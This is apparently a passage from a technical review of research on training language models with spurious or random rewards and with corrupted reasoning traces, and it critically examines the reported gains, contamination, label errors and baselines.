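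If a coin flip decides each reward, the average advantage is zero for both correct and incorrect attempts. Most of a good model's rewarded attempts are correct, but Shao and colleagues point out that this is no reason to expect the model to improve, because most of its penalised attempts are correct too.

### Gains from spurious rewards

The model nevertheless improved. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with five kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It solved 49.4% of them before training, and the last column uses this score as the floor.

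| What earns a reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points | 100% |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 points | 93% |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points | 83% |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points | 74% |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points | 47% |

Other models responded differently. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards. Meta's Llama models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect depended on the test. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, coin-flip rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, rewards other than correct ones changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

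The floor of 49.4% may also be too low. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", it scored 64.4%. With that as the floor, coin-flip rewards retain 6.4 of the 14.1 points gained, or 45%, instead of 74%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the chat template, the standard markup around a user's message, lowered the untrained model's score considerably. Much of the apparent gain from training only returned the model to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat few-shot prompting before anyone claims that its reasoning has improved. Few-shot prompting needs no training and only adds worked examples to the prompt.

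The effect of a better prompt can't explain why random rewards would teach the model the same behaviour. Researchers have proposed three main explanations: clipping, the strength of the model, and contamination.

### Does clipping favour old habits?

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping makes random rewards reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. While a token's probability stays within 20% of its old value, random updates that raise or lower it cancel out on average. Above that range, clipping blocks updates that would raise the probability further but still allows those that lower it, and below the range it does the reverse.

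This favours likely tokens. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it never receives the extra push down. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can pass either.

Shao and colleagues most closely studied a habit they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code while solving a problem and then predicted its output, though it could not run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with rewards decided by coin flips raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

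More frequent use of code would account for only about 10 of the 21 points gained. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising code use to 95.6% would have brought the overall score to about 59.5%. The rest of the gain must come from solving more problems within each style, or from switching to code on problems where it helped more than usual. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the gain came from problems where the model switched from plain language to code.

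Shao and colleagues also encouraged the habit directly by rewarding any response that contained the word "python", which improved the Qwen2.5-Math models but not the others. When they withheld rewards from responses with Python, the box reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for wrong answers still improved its MATH-500 score as much as before. Code reasoning is therefore one of several habits that training can strengthen.

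The evidence that clipping is the cause is weaker. In the main comparison by Shao and colleagues, coin flips helped with clipping and gave no reliable gain without it. But when Shao and colleagues repeated the unclipped training with other random seeds, some runs improved and others got worse. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on the same dataset and found that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

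Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping mainly makes the model more confident by concentrating probability on fewer responses, which helps or hurts depending on whether those responses are correct. Runs with identical settings can end so differently that a handful of them is poor evidence for either account. However, the successful runs without clipping do show that clipping is not necessary for improvement.

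### Do strong models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues argue that what matters is how often the model is already right. Suppose that *n* of the *G* attempts in a group are correct. With correct rewards, the rewards of the correct attempts exceed the group's mean by a certain total. Random rewards reduce that total on average by

*n*(*G* − *n*) / *G*.

In a group of 16 attempts, this loss is 4 if 8 are correct, 3 if 12 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. A strong model loses less, and its results vary less from run to run.

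The formula explains why a strong model is harmed little, but not why it improves. The loss equals the entire advantage that correct rewards would have given the correct attempts, so on average nothing pushes the model towards them. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model with 2 correct attempts out of 16 loses the same 1.75 as a model with 14. Chen and colleagues add that when most attempts are correct, more of the damage comes from failing to reward right answers than from rewarding wrong ones. This distinguishes strong models from weak ones, but it still doesn't explain why a strong model improves.

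Their experiments support the link with model strength. They used rewards assigned by coin flip to train a version of Llama that had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. In one run without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training became unstable around step 150 and accuracy collapsed. The model also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. When they trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without much progress, while the stronger QwQ-32B and the Llama model improved steadily at first.

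Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that contamination isn't the cause. The retrained Llama complicates that conclusion, however, because they also report contamination on MATH-500 in both the model it started from and the model it learned from.

### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues tested for contamination by giving models only the first part of problems. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". From those words, Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest of the problem, which asks how many values of *n* make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B, given the same words, made up a different question.

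They repeated this for whole benchmarks, giving each model the first 60% of every problem. The table shows how often each model reproduced the remaining 40% exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which came out after both models, the figures were 2% and 1%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B must have seen many of the MATH-500 problems, probably with their solutions, because no amount of mathematical skill would let it deduce the exact wording of a missing half-sentence so often.

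To test whether random rewards work by bringing back memorised answers, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until its typical attempt was better than the best of 16 attempts before training. When coin flips decided the rewards, it became unstable and made no reliable gain. When wrong answers were rewarded and right ones penalised, its performance collapsed.

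These results fit the contamination account, but the new arithmetic problems both remove contamination and are harder than those in MATH-500. Their answers are long decimals such as 6490.42220471333, which the model almost never got exactly right, so Wu and colleagues had to replace the usual reward of 0 or 1 with partial credit for close answers. Chen and colleagues would also expect random rewards to fail on problems that a model rarely solves, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

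Wu and colleagues also measured how much the wording of the model's responses before and after training overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. After training with coin flips, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on the new arithmetic. They read the high overlap as a sign that the model was recalling text, but a model that keeps its method and makes fewer slips would also produce high overlap.

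*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for the memorised answers inside the model and identifies layers that it links to retrieving them. But the paper counts a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. That rule would also select questions that the model got right because it had learned to use a better method.

### Were the wrong answers really wrong?

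A more basic problem is that the reward for wrong answers also rewarded some correct ones. Shao and colleagues had taken their wrong labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent mistakes on a large set of training problems. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of these labels and found that 8 were correct.

They identified two causes. Some problems have several valid answers, but the answer key lists only one, so a different valid answer counted as a mistake. In other cases, the label was the listed answer written in a different form, which the checking program failed to recognise. Zhu and Kang then screened the whole dataset.

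1. GPT-5 Pro, a model from OpenAI, listed all the valid answers to each problem.
2. A program for symbolic mathematics compared the supposedly wrong label with every answer on the list.
3. GPT-5 examined the labels that this program still considered wrong and looked for equivalent answers in another form.
4. Zhu and Kang checked 100 of its decisions by hand. They added the kinds of error they found to GPT-5's instructions, ran the step again and checked a new sample.

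This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. If GPT-5 Pro mistakenly listed an invalid answer, at worst a wrong label was lost, which made the dataset smaller but no less wrong.

The final sample of 100 contained no errors, so Zhu and Kang can say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 3%. If the true rate were 3%, a random sample of 100 would contain no errors with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. Their first sample is still puzzling. If only 16.4% of the labels were correct, the chance of finding 8 or more correct labels in a sample of 20 was about 1%, though it may just have been an unlucky draw.

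Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the screened labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than when it was trained on correct labels. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With one attempt per problem, it scored slightly higher than the untrained model. When it had several attempts and only one had to be right, it scored up to 6.1 points lower. So the wrong labels may have made the model's usual answer a little better, but they reduced the range of problems it could solve.

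Zhu and Kang attribute this to the model having produced the incorrect labels itself. It could easily produce the same mistakes again, so its average rewards were 149% higher than with correct labels. It became more certain of its answers early on and had little incentive to explore other methods. Its solutions also got shorter, falling from 1,343 to 932 tokens on AIME.

Zhu and Kang call the earlier finding invalid, and they are clearly right about the data, since 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. It is less clear how much this affected the results. Compared with correct labels, wrong ones lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 5 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment and by 9 in Zhu and Kang's. Zhu and Kang also trained on mixtures of correct and wrong labels. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 when all of them were. If the decline in between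 is roughly even, going from 84% to 100% wrong labels lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points, less than half of the 4-point difference between the two experiments. Zhu and Kang's learning rate and other settings, or chance, may account for some of the rest. A direct test would train models on the screened and unscreened labels with identical settings.

They found similar losses from unintentional errors in BIRD, a widely used dataset for translating ordinary questions into database queries. Of the 600 examples they used, they had to correct 372 by hand. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones. In the mathematics experiments, five variants of GRPO, some designed to cope with noisy rewards, did not make up for wrong labels.

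### Random rewards and random reference answers

Zhu and Kang also tried "random annotations". They gave each problem a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 as its reference answer and rewarded the model for matching it. Accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This is compatible with the gains from coin-flip rewards, because the two procedures give the model very different signals.

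A reward decided by a coin flip does not depend on the response, so the model cannot learn to earn it more often. If the reference answer is random instead, the same wrong number earns the reward every time, and the model can learn to produce it. Chance matches are rare but have a large effect. If one attempt in a group of 16 matches, its advantage is about 3.9, while advantages in a group rewarded by coin flips are usually close to 1 and −1. Rewarding chance matches this strongly probably encourages the model to guess whole numbers instead of working out the answer.

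The survey *Checking the Checkers* draws a similar distinction across 58 studies of faulty rewards. For random errors, it describes the strength of the learning signal by

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers rejected).

J is 1 when rewards are correct and 0 when they are coin flips, so in theory a model learns nothing from coin flips. Reversing 40% of the rewards at random gives J = 0.2, which should slow learning but keep it going in the right direction. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of rewards reversed and 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which J alone does not predict.

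Errors that the model can exploit do far more damage. In another study, a checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A reward for the same word had helped Qwen2.5-Math because writing Python was a good way for that model to solve problems. The effect of a spurious reward therefore depends on whether the behaviour it encourages is useful to the model.

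### Using random rewards to measure a model

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao and colleagues use this dependence to measure what a model can nearly do. Their measure is any lasting improvement from coin-flip rewards, which has to come from abilities the model already had or from the problems themselves.

They applied it to saved versions of OLMo-2, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of the main stage, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly after the start of the next stage, which used more carefully selected and task-focused text, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain these gains, since the problems were new.

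The effect varied widely, though. Across the 12 versions tested from that later stage, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems in the training prompts with random tokens. One kind of prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, while the other consisted entirely of random tokens. They trained the last saved version of OLMo-2 on both kinds, and on two kinds of real question with the same instruction. The model scored 20.5% on the arithmetic test before training.

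| Training prompts | Runs | Best | Average | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 32 | 78.0% | 14.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Exam questions on other subjects | 16 | 86.5% | 23.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 68.5% | 17.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 23.0% | 20.4% | 0 | 0 |

The 68.5% and 23.0% accuracies come from the best of 32 runs, so the gap between them is not strong evidence that an instruction is enough for the model to teach itself arithmetic. On average, accuracy fell slightly with both kinds of random-token prompt, and it fell further with the instruction than without it. Four runs succeeded with the instruction and none without it, but that difference could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.125). The experiment does establish that the instruction made training more volatile. Accuracy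 moved by more than 10 points, up or down, in half of the runs with the instruction and in none of the runs without it.

Choosing the best run also brings back the information that random rewards were supposed to exclude, because the experimenter has to mark all 32 models against the correct answers to know which one is best. The average avoids this problem and is the better measure of what random rewards do.

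A separate experiment shows that the starting model matters even when the training is identical. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of the main stage and one from just after it, on the same responses with the same coin-flip rewards. When the responses came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The training did not use clipping, which is further evidence that random rewards can work without it. Only one of the six planned statistical comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it concerned how much the models changed, not whether they improved.

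The scoring complicates even this comparison. Some versions of OLMo-2 answered the question, then made up another and answered that too, and the scoring program could grade the second answer instead of the first. When Mao and colleagues counted only the text before the next question, the earlier version's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, and training with random rewards lowered it to 21.2%. The later version still improved, from 14.5% to 39.3%, but ended slightly below the earlier version's starting score.

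## Do pretrained models need correct reasoning steps to learn from?

In the experiments on rewards, the models wrote their own reasoning and the reward applied only to the result. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces instead trains a model to reproduce every step. Developers often use it to transfer skills from a strong reasoning model to a weaker one, which is called distillation. The strong model attempts many problems, a program discards the attempts with wrong answers, and the weaker model trains on the rest. If the weaker model benefits because the steps are correct, corrupting the steps should remove most of the benefit.

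Researchers often call a trace "incorrect" if it reaches a wrong final answer through mostly sound steps, if its steps are wrong, or if its steps are right but out of order or from a different problem. These errors have very different effects on training.

### How much of the gain survives

Li and colleagues tried all four kinds of damage on one model. They took 4,618 traces in which the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview had solved a mathematics problem correctly, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. They then damaged the traces, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each damaged version, and averaged each copy's accuracy over four sets of competition problems. For the wrong-answer condition, they instead used an equal number of traces in which QwQ had failed.

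The paper's results table gives the model's average before fine-tuning as 56.7%, but the four scores in that row (84.8, 16.7, 67.5 and 47.6) average 54.2%, the figure given elsewhere in the paper. The table below uses 54.2% as one floor. The other floor is 49.5%, the model's accuracy after training on traces with all the reasoning steps removed, leaving only the written-up solutions.

| Damage to the traces | Average accuracy | Retained share, floor 54.2% | Retained share, floor 49.5% |
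|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | 73% | 81% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% | 83% | 88% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% | 64% | 74% |
| All digits random | 2.7% | None | None |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% | 25% | 46% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 16% | 39% |
| 67% of steps taken from other problems | 52.0% | None | 15% |
| All steps taken from other problems | 44.5% | None | None |

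Li and colleagues describe the result with wrong-answer traces as only 3.2% lower than with correct traces. But correct traces added only about 12 points, so the loss is more than a quarter of the gain. Using the published starting average of 56.7%, the loss would be a third of the gain. On that baseline, the model would keep 67% of the gain when trained on wrong answers, 55% with 70% of digits randomised, and 5% with 67% of steps shuffled.

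The smaller differences are also uncertain. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 3.3 points the model lost there when half the digits were random amount to one problem. Three AIME problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost to wrong answers. OlympiadBench, a much larger test, gives the same ranking, with retained shares of 78% for wrong answers, 66% for 70% random digits and zero for 67% shuffled steps.

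The shuffled traces look better against the second baseline, a model fine-tuned on solutions alone. That fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy, perhaps because it learned to write shorter answers. Measured from this baseline, the model trained on fully shuffled traces kept 39% of the gain, so even badly ordered steps contributed something.

### When only the final answer is wrong

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, studied wrong answers on a larger scale. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 traces with correct answers and 25,778 with incorrect ones. They fine-tuned four models on each set and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics tests.

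| Model | Before | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 79% |

They also repeated the training with a loss function that penalises surprising words less heavily. Over both sets of runs, training on the incorrect traces retained 94.7% of the gain. Llama's share rose from 79% to 95% with the second loss function, so the lower figure may not mean much.

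Yu and colleagues propose that the models mainly learn reasoning behaviours, such as splitting a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation, and rely on facts learned in pretraining. As evidence, they tested the models on the training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of them before training and 34.6% after training only on wrong answers to them, so it had not just memorised the answers in the traces.

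One of their incorrect traces contains only a small error. The problem is to find the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004, in which nearly everything cancels, leaving 2008/4, or 502. The trace cancels the terms properly but numbers them from 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their incorrect traces are nearly correct in this way. Their result therefore shows that models tolerate local errors, but it is little evidence about traces whose reasoning has broken down.

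A trace's final answer is also an unreliable guide to whether its steps are correct. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten traces with right answers and ten with wrong answers from each of two models. Among the traces with wrong answers, 6 of 10 from the first model and 7 of 10 from the second had only minor faults. Among those with right answers, 4 of 10 from the first and 2 of 10 from the second were fundamentally flawed. In one of these flawed traces, the model had to count the ways of choosing four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. It double-counted some cases and left others incomplete, but its total of 3 + 3 + 3 happened to equal the correct answer, 9. Sets of traces sorted by final answer therefore differ less in the quality of their reasoning than the labels "right" and "wrong" suggest.

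Wrong answers do more harm on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 9% of these puzzles when Chandra and colleagues put four worked examples in its prompt. It solved 34% after fine-tuning on traces that reached the target and 18% after fine-tuning on traces that missed it, so the retained share of the gain was 36%. A failed attempt may contain correct arithmetic, but it doesn't show the model how to find the right combination.

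### Correctness or familiarity?

Most surprisingly, Chandra and colleagues found that traces with wrong answers can be better training material than correct human-written solutions. They generated the traces with Gemma-2-27B and fine-tuned smaller models on them. The table shows the best accuracy each model reached during training.

| Test | Model | Human solutions | Model traces, wrong answers | Model traces, right answers |
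|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MATH-500 | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP (programming) | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |

The differences on GSM8K are too large to be due to the choice of questions, but a two-point difference on MATH-500 is only ten problems. Gemma-2-2B also scored 17% on MATH-500 before fine-tuning, when given four worked examples, so the human solutions were a weak standard to beat there.

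Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that wrong-answer traces contain many correct steps, as their reading of the samples suggests. The other is that text written by a language model is closer to what the smaller model would write itself, and so easier to learn from. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2-2B's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.58 on both kinds of model trace, so it predicted the human text less well.

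To test the second explanation, they had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without adding any detail. Training on the paraphrases raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for the larger Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B reached 34% with traces that Gemma-2-27B had written itself and that had right answers. Since the paraphrases were meant to leave the mathematics unchanged, this is good evidence that wording matters. Whether they helped by being closer to the model's own style is less clear, because perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model, fell by only 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873. The paraphrases may also have helped by being more explicit or more neatly laid out.

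### When the steps themselves are wrong

Training on flawed reasoning can lower a model's accuracy even when the wording is familiar to it. Chandra and colleagues also asked Gemma-2-27B for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its traces that reached the right answer to fine-tune Gemma-2-2B. As the flawed share rose from zero to 100% in steps of 25 points, the smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. Its loss at the start of training hardly changed, so the flawed text was about as familiar to it as the sound text. Before fine-tuning, it had scored 12% without any worked examples, so training on flawed solutions alone made it less accurate.

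Li and colleagues' model, by contrast, kept most of its gain when 70% of the digits were random. Its size may have helped, since it has 32 billion parameters, compared with about 2 billion for Gemma-2-2B. Random errors also interfere less with learning than consistent ones. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, a tenth of the replacements will match the original by chance. The original digit then appears 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of the time, and each of the other nine digits 7% of the time. The right digit is still the most common, so a model that learns to write the most common digit will usually write the right one. When all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time and the model can learn only to write numbers at random. This would explain why accuracy held up at 70% but fell to 2.7% at 100%.

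Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) provide some evidence for this distinction in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They studied the mistakes that OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, made on GSM8K and sorted them into six types, such as a miscalculation, a forgotten step or the wrong arithmetic operation. Then they wrote a program that inserted one such mistake into a correct trace and recalculated everything after it. For example, one correct trace contains the steps 6 × 2 = 12 and 12 × 3/2 = 18. If the program drops the division by 2, the second step becomes 12 × 3 = 36 and the final answer becomes 36.

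They inserted the mistake in either the first or the last equation and damaged between 10% and 100% of the traces. They also varied whether the trace, the final answer or both were wrong. With the six types of mistake, this gave 360 damaged datasets (6 × 2 × 3 × 10), plus one intact dataset. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. Average accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 43.61% with intact data to 13.80% when every trace was damaged. Before fine-tuning, the model had solved 21.99% with a single attempt, so training on fully damaged data lowered its accuracy on average.

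Replacing a number with a random one did the least harm of the six mistakes. Most of the others follow a rule that a model can learn. The wrong-operation mistake, for instance, always turns addition into subtraction and multiplication into division. An early mistake also did more harm than a late one, probably because it makes more of the trace wrong.

The most harmful combination was a correct trace with a wrong final answer. A model trained on such data may work out a problem correctly and then write a different number, which the scoring program marks as wrong. Low accuracy here is therefore poor evidence that the model cannot reason. In Yu and colleagues' traces, by contrast, most wrong answers presumably followed from the steps before them.

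Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested the opposite combination, with wrong steps and right answers. One of their questions lists a man's jobs and asks who else employed him while he worked for Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace identifies the time relation as "during" and quotes his job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace gives a different relation and quotes an irrelevant job, but still ends with the right answer.

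| Questions | Model | Answers alone | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (overlapping dates) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI (simple stories) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
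| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces don't necessarily improve the answers. The results support this, but they are weak evidence that correctness doesn't matter when traces do help. In five of the seven comparisons, the models did worse with correct traces than with answers alone, and in a sixth the benefit was 0.3 points, so there was little or no benefit for corruption to remove. Only Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO gained much from correct traces, and incorrect traces retained 74% of that gain.

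After training on incorrect traces for bAbI, neither model ever quoted the right facts in its traces, yet Qwen3-1.7B still answered 95% of the questions correctly. It must have found the answers in the stories without using the facts it had written down.

### When the order is broken or the steps belong elsewhere

Li and colleagues' model lost most of its gain over the untrained model when the steps in its training traces were shuffled, even though each step was left intact. The model's responses show why. More than 92% of them began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. The model had learned this from the shuffled traces, which often begin with a step that revises earlier work. It also referred to calculations and cases that it had never introduced.

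Steps from other problems did even more damage. Li and colleagues took them from traces with correct answers, so each step was coherent by itself, but a step about counting combinations might appear in the middle of a geometry problem. The model trained on this data would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1", though its responses were still long and full of phrases that suggest reflection. In another version of the data, Li and colleagues removed every sentence with such phrases, and accuracy was still 63.0%. So neither length nor the vocabulary of reflection is enough to explain the gain.

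The subtitle "Structure, not content, is what matters!" overstates the findings, because the worst result came from damaging the content by randomising every digit. Randomising 70% of the digits is also less severe than shuffling 67% of the steps, since it leaves the words and many of the numbers intact, while the shuffling breaks most of the links between consecutive steps. The later conference version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), drops the subtitle. Its abstract still calls structure critical to the learning process, but no longer describes the effect of content as minimal. It says that models trained on content errors still make significant gains, while structural errors lead to smaller gains or losses.

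### Can reinforcement learning repair the damage?

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so Misra and colleagues trained all their models further with GRPO and correct rewards. Accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption. The worst of the 360 damaged datasets led to a final score only 1.83 points lower than the intact dataset did.

They then replaced the GSM8K traces with a handful of three-line examples of simple addition. Some were wrong, such as one that gives the sum of 655 and 115 as 26. The table shows accuracy after GRPO for different kinds of fine-tuning.

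| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Intact GSM8K traces | 60.71% |
| Eight correct additions | 60.93% |
| Eight incorrect additions | 69.30% |

Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches the layout of a trace and its answer (form), while reinforcement learning teaches reasoning that leads to correct answers (function). On this view, fine-tuning data needs a consistent layout but not correct reasoning.

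Part of the benefit of form may come from the scoring. The program accepted an answer only if it followed an exact marker, so a model that reasoned well but laid out its answer badly got no credit. The model trained with GRPO alone solved 80.1% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, so it could evidently solve most of them, but unreliably. Prior fine-tuning raised that figure by less than 10 points. The 8-point difference between the two sets of eight probably reflects chance variation between training runs, since there is no obvious reason why wrong additions should prepare a model better than right ones.

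GRPO's rewards gave the model correct information on all 7,473 intact training problems, so the recovery doesn't show that a model can do without such information. Misra and colleagues tested one small model on one set of school problems, and they acknowledge that results may differ for larger models and harder problems.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found that layout alone was not enough for another model, Llama-3.2-3B. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama solved about 30% of the puzzles, while Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60%. Qwen often checked its work and abandoned failed approaches, and Llama rarely did. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on traces that showed these habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better, and it made no difference whether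 the solutions in the traces were correct. When the traces were filled with placeholder text instead, Llama still solved only 30% to 35% of the puzzles.

"Form" thus covers at least two things: the layout of an answer, and habits such as checking and backtracking. OLMo-2-1B may have lacked mainly the layout, and Llama-3.2-3B the habits. Gandhi and colleagues' result also helps explain the losses on Countdown in *Shape of Thought*. The models there were trained without reinforcement learning, so they had only the traces to learn from, and traces that missed the target were much less useful. With reinforcement learning, models could also learn from rewards which attempts succeeded.

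In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, making it continue from a flawed first step on some problems and rewarding it for reaching the right answer. It then solved 41% of ordinary problems, the same as a model trained without flawed steps. On problems that began with a flawed step, it solved 24% and the other model solved 19%, but with 100 test problems this difference could easily be chance.

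### Does fine-tuning teach reasoning or draw it out?

Pretraining had exposed all these models to a great deal of mathematics. Damaged traces may have done little harm because the models could already do most of the steps and only needed to learn when and how to use them.

Yu and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this idea. They gave each model 16 attempts at every problem and recorded its average accuracy and the share of problems it solved at least once. If fine-tuning mainly teaches new skills, both figures should rise substantially, but if it draws out existing ones, average accuracy should rise much more. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on correct traces raised its average accuracy from 19.1% to 42.8%, but the share of problems it solved at least once rose only from 62.8% to 69.6%. With the alternative loss function, average accuracy rose to 44.1% and the share solved at least once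 did not rise. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, both figures rose by about 11 points with the standard loss, so fine-tuning may have taught it more new skills.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on only 444 problems that it could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. The model improved about as much as it did with 3,000 randomly chosen problems. It can't have needed the answers to those 444 problems, though it could still have learned better ways of working through problems from their traces.

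Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning with giving the original model more attempts. On OlympiadBench, one answer from the fine-tuned model was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 answers from the original. The comparison favours the original, because a program with access to the correct answers picked its best attempt. A model that learns to check its own work and choose a good approach without such help is more useful in practice, even if it could already do all the individual steps. Each answer also took more computation after fine-tuning. Training on the 4,618 intact traces made Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's answers on OlympiadBench nearly seven times as long.

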